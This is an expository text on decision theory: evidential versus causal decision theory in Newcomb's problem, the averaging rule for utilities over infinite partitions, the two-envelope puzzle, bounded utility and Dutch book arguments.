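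| Partition | Weights | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the box | Unconditional, with p = 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| Prediction correct or not | Unconditional | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| Content of the box | Conditional | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| Prediction correct or not | Conditional | 990,000 | 11,000 |

Telling the agent to use only states that are independent of her acts does not settle which unconditional calculation is right. The correctness of the prediction is independent of her choice in the sense that its probability is the same whichever act she performs. But with the content of the box fixed, her choice determines whether the prediction was correct. The content of the box is independent of her choice in a different sense: she cannot influence it, although her choice is strong evidence about it.

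With conditional weights, taking one box has the higher utility whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, so the result does not require a nearly infallible predictor.

### The case against valuing acts as news

Many philosophers think that the agent should take both boxes. By the time she chooses, the million is either in the closed box or not, and in both cases she will get 1,000 dollars more by taking both. On this view, the figures 990,000 and 11,000 should not guide her choice, because they measure how welcome it would be to learn that she takes one box or both. Learning that she takes one box would be excellent news because it would indicate that the million is in the closed box, but her choice does not put it there.

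Titelbaum traces the problem to the framework's treatment of acts as events like any other. A sports fan wondering whether to hope that an injured player will appear tonight has no influence over whether the player appears, so the value of the news is all there is to measure. Someone choosing an act, however, can ask what the act would bring about.

Titelbaum also describes a more ordinary case, in which he is at a bar, wondering whether to order a third cocktail. People with addictive personalities are more likely both to order one and to become smokers. His personality is already fixed, and the drink will not affect whether he takes up smoking. He gives the drink a utility of −99 if he becomes a smoker and 1 if he does not, and gives stopping now utilities of −100 and 0, so the drink is worth 1 more to him either way. If s is the probability that he becomes a smoker given that he orders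 the drink, and t the probability given that he does not, then ordering has a utility of 1 − 100s and stopping has a utility of −100t. By Jeffrey's rule, he should stop if s exceeds t by more than one percentage point. The philosopher Brian Skyrms called this kind of abstinence "a futile attempt to manipulate the cause by suppressing its symptoms".

Evidential decision theory is the view that an agent should choose the act with the highest utility by Jeffrey's rule. Causal decision theorists think she should instead choose by what her acts would bring about. They can accept the arithmetic above and agree that the averaging rule correctly measures how good it would be to learn that an event is true, including an act. But they deny that an agent should choose her acts by that measure.

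### Holding fixed what the act cannot influence

One repair keeps unconditional weights but restricts the partitions. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, states causal decision theory this way. The agent divides the possibilities into "dependency hypotheses", a term from a 1981 paper by the philosopher David Lewis. Each hypothesis specifies completely how the things she cares about depend on what she does. The utility of an act A is the sum, over all dependency hypotheses K, of P(K) times the utility of doing A if K is true.

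In Newcomb's problem there are two such hypotheses. If the closed box contains the million, taking only that box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,001,000. If it is empty, taking only that box yields nothing and taking both yields 1,000. When the problem is divided this way, by the box's content, the agent should take both because she gets 1,000 more in either case. Dividing it by whether the prediction is correct is not admissible, because her choice influences that.

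The same method handles the parked car without conditional weights. The driver should divide the possibilities by how the man would respond to his choice, not by whether damage occurs, since the driver can influence that. Suppose the driver gives probability 0.85 to damage occurring only if he refuses, 0.05 to its occurring whatever he does, and 0.10 to its not occurring in any case. Paying then has a utility of 0.85 × (−10) + 0.05 × (−410) + 0.10 × (−10) = −30, and refusing has a utility of 0.90 × (−400) = −360. Jeffrey's rule gave the same figures. So the parked car is a reason to reject a badly chosen partition with unconditional weights, but it does not favour evidential over causal decision theory.

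Sometimes an act and a state together do not determine the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a person who refuses a bet on a coin that nobody tosses. If he had accepted, he might have won or lost 100 dollars, and there is no fact about which. Lewis, Skyrms and the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel deal with such cases by using objective chances. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* explains that Lewis denied that there is always a fact about what outcome an act would have had, but thought there is a fact about what the chances would have been. The agent therefore averages twice. She weights the possible outcomes within each hypothesis by their chances conditional on the act, then weights the results by the unconditional probabilities of the hypotheses.

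The repair requires the agent to know which partitions she may use, and she cannot work this out from probabilities alone. Joyce discusses two conditions that the philosopher Allan Gibbard added to Savage's theory for this purpose. The agent must be certain what each act would lead to in each state, in every respect she cares about, and she must be certain that which state holds does not depend on what she does. Both ways of dividing Newcomb's problem meet the first condition, but only the division by content meets the second.

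### Probability on a supposition

In 1999, Joyce changed the weights instead of restricting the partitions. He distinguished two ways of supposing that something is true. An agent can suppose that she takes both boxes by treating it as a fact she has learned, and revise her opinion of the predictor's guess accordingly. Or she can suppose that she were to take both boxes, while holding fixed everything her choice does not affect.

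Suppose that before choosing, the agent thinks she is as likely to take one box as both. Her probabilities are:

- one box and the million is there: 0.495
- one box and the closed box is empty: 0.005
- both boxes and the million is there: 0.005
- both boxes and the closed box is empty: 0.495

To find the conditional probability of the million given that she takes both boxes, she deletes the two one-box cases and rescales what is left, which gives 0.005/0.5 = 0.01. To make the causal supposition, she can use a method called imaging, which Briggs describes. She moves the probability of each one-box case to the case that would have obtained if she had taken both, which is the two-box case with the same content in the closed box. The million then has a probability of 0.495 + 0.005 = 0.5, the same as before the supposition.

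On this supposition, taking both boxes has a utility of 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000. On the corresponding supposition for taking one box, the utility is 500,000. Either partition now gives these figures. If she were to take both boxes, the prediction would be correct only if the closed box were empty, which has a probability of 0.5. Partitioning by whether the prediction is correct therefore gives 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1,001,000 = 501,000. From the causal point of view, the earlier calculation was mistaken because it gave a correct prediction a weight of 0.99 for both acts, as though her choice had no effect on whether the prediction was correct.

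Joyce requires that each supposition C come with a complete set of probabilities, written P(X‖C), which obey the usual axioms and give C itself a probability of one. He defines the utility of an event on that supposition as the average utility of its most specific parts, weighted by those probabilities. The averaging rule then holds relative to each supposition, however the event is partitioned, by the argument in the derivation from worlds. If the probabilities on a supposition are the ordinary conditional ones, the result is Jeffrey's theory. Joyce shows that a single representation theorem can support both evidential and causal decision theory. He concludes that the two differ only about the perspective from which an agent should evaluate her acts, and are not rival accounts of value.

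Suppositions also let an agent evaluate acts she has already ruled out. A driver who is certain that he will pay for protection gives refusing a probability of zero, so Jeffrey's rule leaves the utility of refusing undefined. The driver also cannot say that driving away would have been better than refusing, since he is certain he will do neither. Jeffrey replied that one can distinguish the agent's utilities before she decides from her utilities afterwards. Joyce thinks this is correct but insufficient, because people often justify a choice by comparing alternatives they have rejected. He recommends that evidential decision theorists adopt conditional probabilities that remain defined when the condition has a probability of zero. Other critics, including Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, hold that an agent should not assign any probabilities to the acts she is deliberating about. If they are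 right, Jeffrey's weights are undefined for every act she is considering. Causal decision theory permits probabilities for these acts but does not need them.

### The evidential reply

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, explain why someone might still prefer ordinary conditional weights. If an agent wants to know how much utility she would get from performing an act A, only the worlds in which she performs it matter, and the probability of a dependency hypothesis K in those worlds is P(K|A). An evidential decision theorist picks the act with the best distribution of outcomes, while a causal decision theorist picks the act with the best distribution holding fixed everything outside her control. Isaacs and Levinstein say that when the two policies are described this way, it is far from clear that the evidential one is irrational.

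Evidential decision theorists can also point out that if many people face Newcomb's problem, those who take one box will leave with 990,000 dollars on average, and those who take both with 11,000. Philosophers call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" objection to causal decision theory, and *Newcomb University* cites a version by Arif Ahmed. Causal decision theorists answer that the people who took one box found a million because the predictor had put it there, and that each of them would have had 1,000 more by taking both. The averages compare people who faced different boxes. An evidential decision theorist will accept this but add that the agent's choice is her best evidence about which kind of box she faces.

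Kment argues in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that Newcomb's problem supports causal decision theory, that other examples, due to Ahmed, support evidential decision theory, and that a new account is needed to get every case right. So a verdict on Newcomb's problem alone would not show which weights an agent should always use when she chooses.

According to Schwarz's blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour have suggested that the two sides agree about rational choice, and that everyone should use Jeffrey's formula. The result depends on whether the agent regards her choice as an intervention, which makes the act independent of its usual causes. In an experiment, for example, participants may take a pill because the researchers pay them to, so their taking it does not indicate that they care about their health. An agent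 who saw her choice this way would think it unconnected to the traits the predictor relied on. She would give the million the same probability whichever act she assumed, so Jeffrey's formula would rate taking both boxes 1,000 higher. But she could see her choice this way only if she doubted that the predictor's 99% record applied to her.

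## Does the rule hold when an event has infinitely many parts?

The averaging rule has so far applied to events with finitely many parts, but an event can also be divided into infinitely many, such as one for each number of times a coin might land heads before it first lands tails. The rule still holds for these divisions if the agent's probabilities are countably additive and her expected utility is finite. If her probabilities are not countably additive, every part of an event may be worth 100 while the event itself is worth 50. If her expected utility is not finite, she may have no reason to make a trade now even though she is sure she will want to make it once she has looked at what she holds.

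### Finite and countable additivity

Probabilities are finitely additive if, for any two incompatible events, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. Applying this repeatedly covers any finite number of incompatible events, but not an infinite list. Countable additivity further requires that, for any infinite list of incompatible events E1, E2, E3 and so on, the probability that one of them is true is the limit of the sums P(E1), P(E1) + P(E2), P(E1) + P(E2) + P(E3), ...

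Under finite additivity, "one of the parts is true" is at least as probable as "one of the first n parts is true" for every n, so its probability is at least the limit of those probabilities as n grows. But it may be greater. For example, an agent could be certain that someone will press a button on some day, while giving each particular day a probability of zero. The first hundred days then have a total probability of zero, so the agent is certain that the press will come after day 100.

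Agreement on every finite partition does not guarantee agreement on an infinite one, because a finite partition of "someone presses the button" must include a part like "after day 100", which holds all the probability that the individual days lack. The partition into single days has no such part.

The statistician Bruno de Finetti defended probabilities that are not countably additive. Countable additivity rules out a lottery in which every positive whole number is equally likely to win, because the probabilities would add up to zero if each were zero and to infinity if each were positive. De Finetti thought a person could coherently believe that a lottery was like this.

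### A whole outside the range of its parts

The mathematician Lester Dubins studied examples like this one in the 1970s. Someone will draw a ticket that is either red or blue and has a positive whole number on it. Let A be the event that it is red and B the event that it is blue, each with probability 1/2. Red tickets 1, 2, 3 and so on have probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1/2. Each blue ticket has probability zero. These probabilities are finitely additive but not countably additive, because the probabilities of the individual blue tickets add up to zero, while B has probability 1/2.

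Suppose the agent values every red ticket at 100 and every blue one at 0. Dividing the draw by colour gives it a utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. The draw can also be divided by number. The number 1 can be drawn on a red ticket, with probability 1/4, or on a blue ticket, with probability zero. Given that the number is 1, the ticket is therefore certain to be red, so the event "the number is 1" is worth 100. The same is true of every other number, so every part of the draw is worth 100 even though the draw itself is worth 50.

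The weighted sum over all the numbers gives the correct utility here, 50, but only because the blue tickets are worth nothing. The probabilities of the numbers add up to 1/2, so the sum is not an average, and adding 100 to every utility would raise the sum by only 50.

Probabilities are conglomerable in a partition if the probability of any event lies within the range of its conditional probabilities given the parts. The agent's probabilities are not conglomerable, because A has a probability of 1/2 but a probability of 1 given any number. Her utilities violate the corresponding condition, that the utility of a whole lies within the range of the utilities of its parts. The averaging rule guarantees this condition for finite partitions, but the condition needs further support for infinite ones.

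Leaving events of probability zero out of the ranking, as Jeffrey does, would not help. Suppose each blue ticket has 1/99 of the probability of the red ticket with the same number. The probabilities of the individual blue tickets then add up to only about 0.005, but finite additivity still allows B to have a probability of 1/2. Each number is now worth 99, and the draw is still worth 50.

### Paying not to know

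The failure affects what the agent chooses. Suppose she can have either the draw or a prize worth 80. She prefers the prize, since the draw is worth 50. But if she learned the number on the ticket, she would prefer the draw, whatever the number was.

She can foresee that learning the number would lead her to trade something she now values at 80 for something she now values at 50, so she should be willing to give up as much as 30 to avoid finding out. The information is free and relevant, and she could ignore it if she were able to stick to her present plan.

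The statistician I. J. Good published a theorem in 1967 that free evidence cannot lower an agent's expected utility. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists the conditions the theorem needs. The states must be independent of the agent's acts, she must be consistent over time, and her probabilities must be countably additive and add up to one. The paper cites Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2008), who show that the guarantee can fail for probabilities that are only finitely additive. An agent who accepts de Finetti's lottery therefore has to accept that she may be better off, by her own estimate, not knowing which ticket was drawn.

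### Bolker's theorem gives countable additivity

Descriptions of Bolker's theorem differ on whether the probabilities it provides are finitely or countably additive. London and Mohseni describe them as finitely additive. Samet and Schmeidler say that Bolker assumes continuity and derives countably additive probabilities, whereas they and Savage don't assume continuity and derive only finitely additive ones. In Joyce's extension of Bolker's theorem, the probabilities are also countably additive.

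Bolker's theorem does not apply to this agent because she violates its continuity condition, which rules out sudden jumps in preference as a sequence of events approaches its limit. Consider the events "the number is 1", "the number is 1 or 2", "the number is 1, 2 or 3" and so on, whose limit is the whole draw. Each of these events is worth 100, and the draw is worth 50. The agent prefers an event worth 75 to the draw, so continuity requires her to prefer it to every event far enough along in the sequence. But she prefers every event in the sequence to the one worth 75.

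The argument generalises to an event E with infinitely many parts. Let Rn be the remainder after the first n parts, the event that one of the later parts is true. Countable additivity fails for E only if the probability of Rn stays above some positive number however large n is. Take an event C that is incompatible with Rn once n is large. As n grows, "C or Rn" shrinks towards C, so by continuity its utility approaches U(C). But Rn keeps a substantial share of the probability of "C or Rn", so the utility of Rn must also approach U(C). By the same reasoning, it must approach U(D) for another such event D, which is impossible if C and D have different utilities. Unless the agent is indifferent between all events, two such events exist, so the probability of Rn must shrink to zero.

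The averaging rule for infinite partitions then follows. By the finite rule, the utility of "one of the first n parts" is a weighted average of the utilities of those parts. By continuity, this average approaches U(E) as n grows. Since the remainder's probability vanishes, the weights approach the probabilities of the parts given E:

U(E) = P(E1|E)U(E1) + P(E2|E)U(E2) + P(E3|E)U(E3) + …

London and Mohseni's description is weaker than it could be but not false, because they include continuity among Bolker's conditions and countably additive probabilities are also finitely additive. The derivation doesn't need to deal with partitions too large to list, because Averaging rules them out. Broome points out that Averaging excludes events of probability zero, apart from contradictions, and at most 10 incompatible events can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most 100 a probability of 1/100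 or more, and so on.

Continuity has the same effect on comparisons of probability. *Subjective inference* (2025) describes Villegas's 1964 theorem that the usual axioms for "more probable than", together with a continuity axiom and an axiom against indivisible events, yield a unique probability measure. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) adds a continuity condition on preferences and uses this theorem to derive countable additivity. So one can derive countable additivity from preferences, but has to assume continuity. De Finetti would reject that assumption for the same reason he rejected countable additivity.

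### The two envelopes

Countable additivity alone does not ensure that the rule holds when an event has infinitely many parts. In the two-envelope puzzle, an agent receives one of two envelopes at random, knowing that one contains twice as much money as the other. In 1995, Broome devised a version that specifies all the probabilities. The envelopes contain 1 and 2 dollars with probability 1/3, 2 and 4 with probability 2/9, 4 and 8 with probability 4/27, and in general 2^n and 2^(n+1) with probability 2^n/3^(n+1), where n starts at 0. The probabilities add up to one. We assume that utility equals money.

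Suppose the agent opens her envelope and finds 2 dollars. The pair is either 1 and 2, which had a probability of 3/9, or 2 and 4, which had a probability of 2/9. She was as likely to receive the larger amount as the smaller, so the other envelope contains 1 dollar with probability 3/5 and 4 dollars with probability 2/5. It is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2. The ratio of three to two is the same for every amount x above 1, so the other envelope is always worth

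0.6 × x/2 + 0.4 × 2x = 1.1x

If she finds 1 dollar, the other envelope must contain 2, so she should want to swap. If she finds more than 1 dollar, she should be willing to pay up to a tenth of that amount to swap. So she should want to swap whatever she finds. But before she opens her envelope, nothing distinguishes it from the other one. If she opened the other envelope instead, then by the same calculation she should want to keep her own.

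The puzzle involves three ways of dividing the same event. Swapping looks good in every part if we divide the event by the amount in her envelope, but bad in every part if we divide it by the amount in the other envelope. If we divide it by which pair of amounts the envelopes contain, swapping has an expected gain of zero in every part, since she is as likely to gain the difference as to lose it.

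The three results differ because they group the same terms differently. For the pair 1 and 2, swapping gains 1 dollar with probability 1/6 and loses 1 dollar with probability 1/6, which contributes 1/6 and −1/6 to the expected gain. The next pair contributes 2/9 and −2/9, and the one after that 8/27 and −8/27, growing by a third each time. Grouping the terms by pair gives (1/6 − 1/6) + (2/9 − 2/9) + …, which is zero. Grouping them by the amount in her envelope gives 1/6 + (2/9 − 1/6) + (8/27 − 2/9) + …, where every group is positive and the total grows without limit. Rearranging a finite sum never changes the total, but here the gains and the losses each add up to infinity, so the total depends on the order.

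The expected amount in an envelope is infinite too. The average of the two amounts in pair n is 1.5 × 2^n, and multiplying it by the pair's probability gives 0.5 × (4/3)^n, which also grows by a third with each pair. Assigning both envelopes infinite utility would at least make the agent indifferent between them before she looks, but she would not prefer an envelope with an extra 1,000 dollars in it, because its utility would also be infinite.

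Broome shows that Averaging, one of Bolker's conditions on preference, rules out infinite values for V, the product of an event's probability and utility. If V were infinite for an event, combining the event with a worse one would leave its utility unchanged, but Averaging requires the combination to be worse than the original event. An agent who meets Bolker's conditions therefore cannot both value money linearly and believe that someone has filled the envelopes by Broome's method.

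### Bounded utility

The simplest way to avoid infinite expectations is to put an upper and a lower limit on utility. Suppose that any amount above 1,024 dollars is worth no more to the agent than 1,024. If she finds less than that in her envelope, she should still swap. If she finds exactly 1,024, the other envelope is worth 0.4 × 1,024 + 0.6 × 512 = 716.8, so she should keep her own. If she finds more, she is indifferent. The expected gains from swapping smaller amounts total about 2.22, and so does the expected loss from swapping 1,024. The expected gain from swapping is therefore zero, however she divides the event.

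According to *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015), Savage's conditions imply that utility is bounded but that probability is only finitely additive. Savage's theory therefore excludes the two envelopes but allows agents like the one with the red and blue tickets, whose utilities are all 0 or 100. In Bolker's theory, probability is countably additive but utility may be unbounded. If probability is countably additive and utility is bounded, the averaging rule holds for every countable partition.

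A bound on utility also affects choices outside bizarre games. If the maximum utility is 100 and the agent's present situation is worth 99, she must refuse a gamble with a 2% risk of falling to 0, however good the other outcomes are, because the gamble is worth at most 98. Someone who thinks that saving twice as many lives is always twice as good cannot have a bounded utility function.

In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, it is also less clear what it means for utilities to be bounded. Suppose that the parts of an event have utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on, with probabilities of 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on. The utilities are unbounded, but the event's utility is 3/2 + 3/4 + 3/8 + … = 3. The same preferences can also be represented by replacing each utility u with 4u/(u + 1) and multiplying its probability by (u + 1)/4. The new probabilities still add up to one, and no utility reaches 4. Broome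 notes that utilities unbounded in only one direction can always be made bounded in this way, so unbounded utilities need not mean that anything is extremely desirable. If utilities are unbounded both above and below, no such change is possible, and the agent's preferences determine her probabilities uniquely.

### Unbounded utility and its limits

Recent results show how much an agent with unbounded utilities has to give up. Paul Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) contains a short argument that doesn't use expected utility. Suppose there is a bad outcome X0 and an endless series of better ones, X1, X2, X3, ..., each so much better than the last that the agent would exchange Xn for a fifty-fifty chance of Xn+1 or X0. Let L be a lottery that gives X1 with probability 1/2, X2 with probability 1/4, X3 with probability 1/8 and so on.

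We can now replace every prize Xn in L with a fifty-fifty chance of Xn+1 or X0. The agent regards each replacement as an improvement, so the new lottery should be better than L. It gives X0 with probability 1/2, X2 with probability 1/4, X3 with probability 1/8 and so on. But this is L with X1 replaced by X0, so it should be worse. The agent must therefore either deny that improving every prize in a lottery improves the lottery, or refuse to rank lotteries like L at all. Introducing infinite utilities would not help, because the argument uses only comparisons.

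Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs reached a related conclusion in *Infinite Prospects* (2021). They considered people whose preferences lead to the St Petersburg paradox, in which a prize doubles each time a coin lands heads and the game ends at the first tails. If the utility of the prize also keeps doubling, the game has infinite expected utility. Russell and Isaacs showed that these people violate an infinite version of Savage's principle that one act is better than another if it is better whichever of several events occurs. Like the agent with the tickets, they will sometimes pay to avoid information.

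The Jeffrey–Bolker framework partly avoids this problem. L and the St Petersburg game both combine outcomes with probabilities chosen for the purpose. Broome notes that Jeffrey's agent does not have to rank such gambles, because she considers only the odds she believes. In one of Broome's examples, the possibilities are the points between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and the utility at x is log x − log(1 − x). This utility falls without limit near 0 and rises without limit near 1, but the upper half of the interval has a utility of about 1.39, the lower half about −1.39, and the whole interval 0.

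But this escape depends on what the agent believes. If utility equals money and she thinks there is even a one-in-a-million chance that someone filled two envelopes by Broome's method, the expected amount is still infinite, since a millionth of an infinite amount is infinite. To keep unbounded utilities, she has to give such possibilities a probability of exactly zero, or probabilities that fall fast enough as the stakes rise for the sum to converge. She would be adjusting her beliefs to protect her utilities, and her evidence might not support the adjustment.

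### Requiring the rule only for finite partitions

One could instead give up the rule for infinite partitions. Samet and Schmeidler's theory in effect does this, since it has no continuity condition. Limiting the rule to finite partitions also suits an agent who can think of only finitely many events at once. Everything the job applicant did with her utilities of 80 and 20 would remain correct.

The two envelopes show a problem with applying the rule only to finite partitions. Suppose the agent does this and values her envelope at 10. The amounts up to 128 dollars, weighted by their probabilities, contribute about 10.99 to the total. "My envelope contains more than 128 dollars" has a probability of about 0.049, and it must contribute −0.99 to bring the total down to 10. Its utility is therefore about −20, even though the smallest amount above 128 dollars that the envelope could contain is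 256 dollars. She has not broken the rule for any finite partition, yet she would pay to avoid learning that she has more than 128 dollars and would be pleased to learn that she has any particular amount above that.

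## What goes wrong for an agent whose utilities do not add up?

If an agent's utility for an event is not the weighted average of the utilities of its parts, the usual objection is that a dealer could offer her a series of trades, each acceptable to her, that together leave her worse off whatever happens. If the event's utility lies outside the range of its parts' utilities, the dealer can do this with one purchase and one sale, without knowing anything about her beliefs. If it lies inside that range but isn't the weighted average, he also has to bet with her at her own odds. Whether such losses show that she is irrational depends on whether she would have to accept the trades.

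### A whole that is better than each of its parts

Suppose the job applicant values taking the post at 85, but values it at 80 if it becomes permanent and at 20 if it lapses. She has accepted the post, and the employer is about to announce whether it will be permanent. Her situation is worth 85 to her now, but will be worth only 80 or 20 after the announcement. She would therefore give up 4 units of utility to have the announcement postponed, although it has no effect on whether the post lasts. The agent with the red and blue tickets also gave something up to stay ignorant, but that example needed an event with infinitely many parts, and this one needs only two.

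A dealer can get more from her. He could issue a claim on the post that pays its holder the utility the post provides, with all payments in units of utility. Before the announcement he sells her the claim for 84, less than she thinks it is worth. Afterwards she values it at 80 or 20, and he buys it back for 81 or 21. She has lost 3 or 63, and the dealer has his claim back. If she had valued the post at 15, below both of its parts, he could have bought a claim from her for 16 and sold it back for 79 or 19, and she would again have lost 63 or 3.

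Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump. The standard example involves preferences that run in a circle. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. He is about to receive a slice with mushrooms and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. He then swaps pineapple for onions and onions for mushrooms for free, so he is back to mushrooms and has lost a penny.

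### A whole in the wrong place between its parts

Now suppose the applicant values taking the post at 50. This is compatible with her utilities of 80 and 20, since someone who thought the post had an even chance of becoming permanent would have all three. The dealer's earlier method no longer guarantees a profit, because if he sells her the claim for 49 and the post becomes permanent, he must pay at least 80 to get it back. He needs insurance against permanence, which the applicant will sell him cheaply because she thinks permanence has a probability of only one quarter.

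He uses contracts that depend on a condition. A claim given E pays the utility realised if E is true. If E is false, the contract is cancelled and the seller refunds the price. A called-off bet on A given E is also refunded if E is false, but if E is true it pays a fixed stake if A is true and nothing otherwise. Suppose the applicant will buy or sell a claim at the utility she assigns to its condition, and a called-off bet at her probability of A given E times the stake.

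She buys the claim given E for 50, and sells the claims given "E and A" and "E and not-A" for 80 and 20. Whether the post becomes permanent or lapses, she receives the realised utility on the claim she bought and pays the same amount on one she sold, so only the prices affect her net result. She gains 80 − 50 = 30 if the post becomes permanent and loses 50 − 20 = 30 if it lapses. She also sells a called-off bet on A given E with a stake of 60. At her odds its price is 15, so she loses 45 on the bet if the post becomes permanent and gains 15 if it lapses, which leaves her with a total loss of 15 in either case.

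If she turns the post down, all these contracts are void and she loses nothing. The dealer therefore sells her an ordinary bet that pays 15 if she takes the post. She gives taking the post a probability of 0.4, so she pays 6 for the bet. If she takes the post, the 15 she wins only cancels her other losses, so she loses 6 whether she takes it or not.

| Trade | E and A | E and not-A | Not E |
|---|---|---|---|
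| Buys the claim given E for 50 | u − 50 | u − 50 | 0 |
| Sells the claim given "E and A" for 80 | 80 − u | 0 | 0 |
| Sells the claim given "E and not-A" for 20 | 0 | 20 − u | 0 |
| Sells a called-off bet on A given E, stake 60, for 15 | −45 | 15 | 0 |
| Buys a bet on E, stake 15, for 6 | 9 | 9 | −6 |
| Total | −6 | −6 | −6 |

Spohn and Levi would rule out the bet on E because it needs a probability for her own choice. Without that bet, she still loses 15 if she takes the post.

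A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a net loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes how such sets support the laws of probability. Dutch books also explain the price of the called-off bet. The applicant's customer would receive the same payouts from two ordinary bets. A bet of 60 on "E and A" costs 0.1 × 60 = 6, and a bet of 15 on "not E", which supplies the refund, costs 0.6 × 15 = 9, for a total of 15. If the applicant charged anything else for the called-off bet, the dealer could profit from the difference whatever happened.

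### The size of the loss

The gap between 50 and the 35 that the averaging rule requires is 15, and the sure loss of 6 is this gap times P(E). The same is true of any event with two parts:

Sure loss = P(E) × the gap between U(E) and [P(A|E)U(E and A) + P(not-A|E)U(E and not-A)]

The agent's result from the three claims depends on whether A is true. The two possible results differ by U(E and A) − U(E and not-A), which is 60 in the example. A called-off bet with that difference as its stake makes them equal. The agent then loses an amount equal to the gap whenever E is true, and a bet on E with the gap as its stake turns this into a smaller but certain loss. If E has more than two parts, she sells one claim and one called-off bet on each part, with the part's utility as the stake.

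When the agent's utility for the whole event is too low, the dealer reverses his trades in the three claims and the called-off bet, but he still sells her a bet on E whose stake is the gap. The cautious applicant who counted losses double valued the post at about 28.6, which is 6.4 too low, so she would lose about 2.6. If P(E) is zero, the formula gives no loss, and the averaging rule sets no utility for E.

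The formula is simpler in terms of V, the product of an event's probability and its utility. The applicant's V for taking the post is 0.4 × 50 = 20, but her values of V for its two parts are 8 and 6, which total 14. The sure loss is the difference, 6. In a Dutch book against someone whose probabilities don't add up, the dealer likewise sells at the higher total and buys at the lower one.

Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, gives an example involving a change of mind. An agent sells a bet for 50 cents and later, if a certain condition holds, buys it back for 60. She also pays 2 cents for a side bet that returns 10 cents if the condition holds, so she gives the condition a probability of one fifth. Her sure loss is 2 cents, a fifth of the 10-cent difference between the selling and buying prices.

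### One thing at two prices

Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, thinks the dealer only illustrates a flaw that the agent already has. On his view, it therefore doesn't matter that no dealers trade in utility, or that the applicant could refuse to do business with them if they did. He cites the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1926 that if someone's mental condition violated the laws of preference, his choices would depend on the form in which he was offered the options, "which would be absurd". Armendt uses the term "divided-mind inconsistency" for the flaw he sees in an agent who is open to a Dutch book, which is that the agent gives the same option two different values at once.

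The applicant values the claim given E at 50 when the dealer offers it as a single claim. He could also offer her the claims on the two parts together with a called-off bet on A. This package is equivalent to the claim given E, since it pays u if she takes the post, whether or not the post becomes permanent. Yet at her own prices it costs 35.

Armendt claims only that the inconsistency is a flaw in the agent's evaluations, not that she is crazy or blameworthy. The flaw may be minor, and a large enough reward could make it worth having. This conclusion is more modest and more plausible than the claim that incoherent agents end up poor. It also leaves open which number she should change. She would be coherent if she lowered the utility of taking the post to 35, raised the probability of permanence to one half, or raised the utility of lapsing to 40.

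De Finetti had another argument for coherence that doesn't involve dealers. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane explain in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* that he imagined a forecaster who receives the square of each error as a penalty, and showed that this leads to the same concept of coherence as the gambling argument. Suppose the applicant treats 50, 80 and 20 as forecasts of the utility realised, each void if its condition is false. She also gives permanence a probability of 0.25, and we multiply the error in that forecast by 60 to put it on a similar scale.

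If the post becomes permanent and provides 80, her errors are 30, 0 and 45, for a penalty of 900 + 0 + 2,025 = 2,925. If it lapses and provides 20, they are 30, 0 and 15, for a penalty of 1,125. The coherent forecasts 45, 85, 25 and one third have a penalty of 35² + 5² + 40² = 2,850 if the post becomes permanent and 25² + 5² + 20² = 1,050 if it lapses. They do better by 75 in both cases, and would do so even if the realised utilities were not 80 and 20. This argument requires no trades, but it does assume that squaring is the right way to penalise errors. Schervish and his co-authors give conditions under which other penalties would also work, but only for forecasts of events.

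### Can utility be bought and sold?

The claims pay out "the utility realised", but in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework there may be no such quantity. If every event divides into more specific ones, the applicant may never fully find out how good the post was. This problem is limited, because u cancels in every column of the table. Once everyone knows that the post is permanent, the claim given E and the claim given "E and A" are the same claim, so nobody needs to measure what it pays. The applicant must still be willing to pay 50 for that claim, however.

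One could use money instead, but money does not measure everything she cares about. Armendt describes a traveller who has 2 dollars, needs 1 for the bus, and would prefer a cab, which costs 6. He would bet a dollar to win 6 if a die shows a six, and would make the same bet on a five. But he wouldn't make both bets, because if he lost both he would have to walk. Armendt's solution is to pay out the bets in quantities of value, which brings back the question of how to trade in value.

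The bets must also not affect the events. Schwarz points out that someone may be confident of a proposition but have good reason not to bet on it, because buying the bet would make it false. The applicant stands to lose 45 on one of her contracts if her post becomes permanent, which might affect how hard she works to keep it. Strictly, "I take the post" and "I take the post while holding these contracts" are different events, and her utility for one does not determine her utility for the other. Deriving a sure loss also requires reintroducing the invented gambles that Jeffrey's theory left out.

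### Accepting all the trades together

If the dealer showed the applicant the whole table, she would see a loss of 6 in every column and decline. But the argument assumes that if she would accept each transaction separately, she will accept them all together. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) states this as the Package Principle: if an agent ought to pay X for one bet and Y for another, she ought to pay X + Y for both. Schwarz notes that even the Dutch book for adding two probabilities needs at least three bets, and that an agent who cares about the net outcome of all her transactions has no clear reason to make all three.

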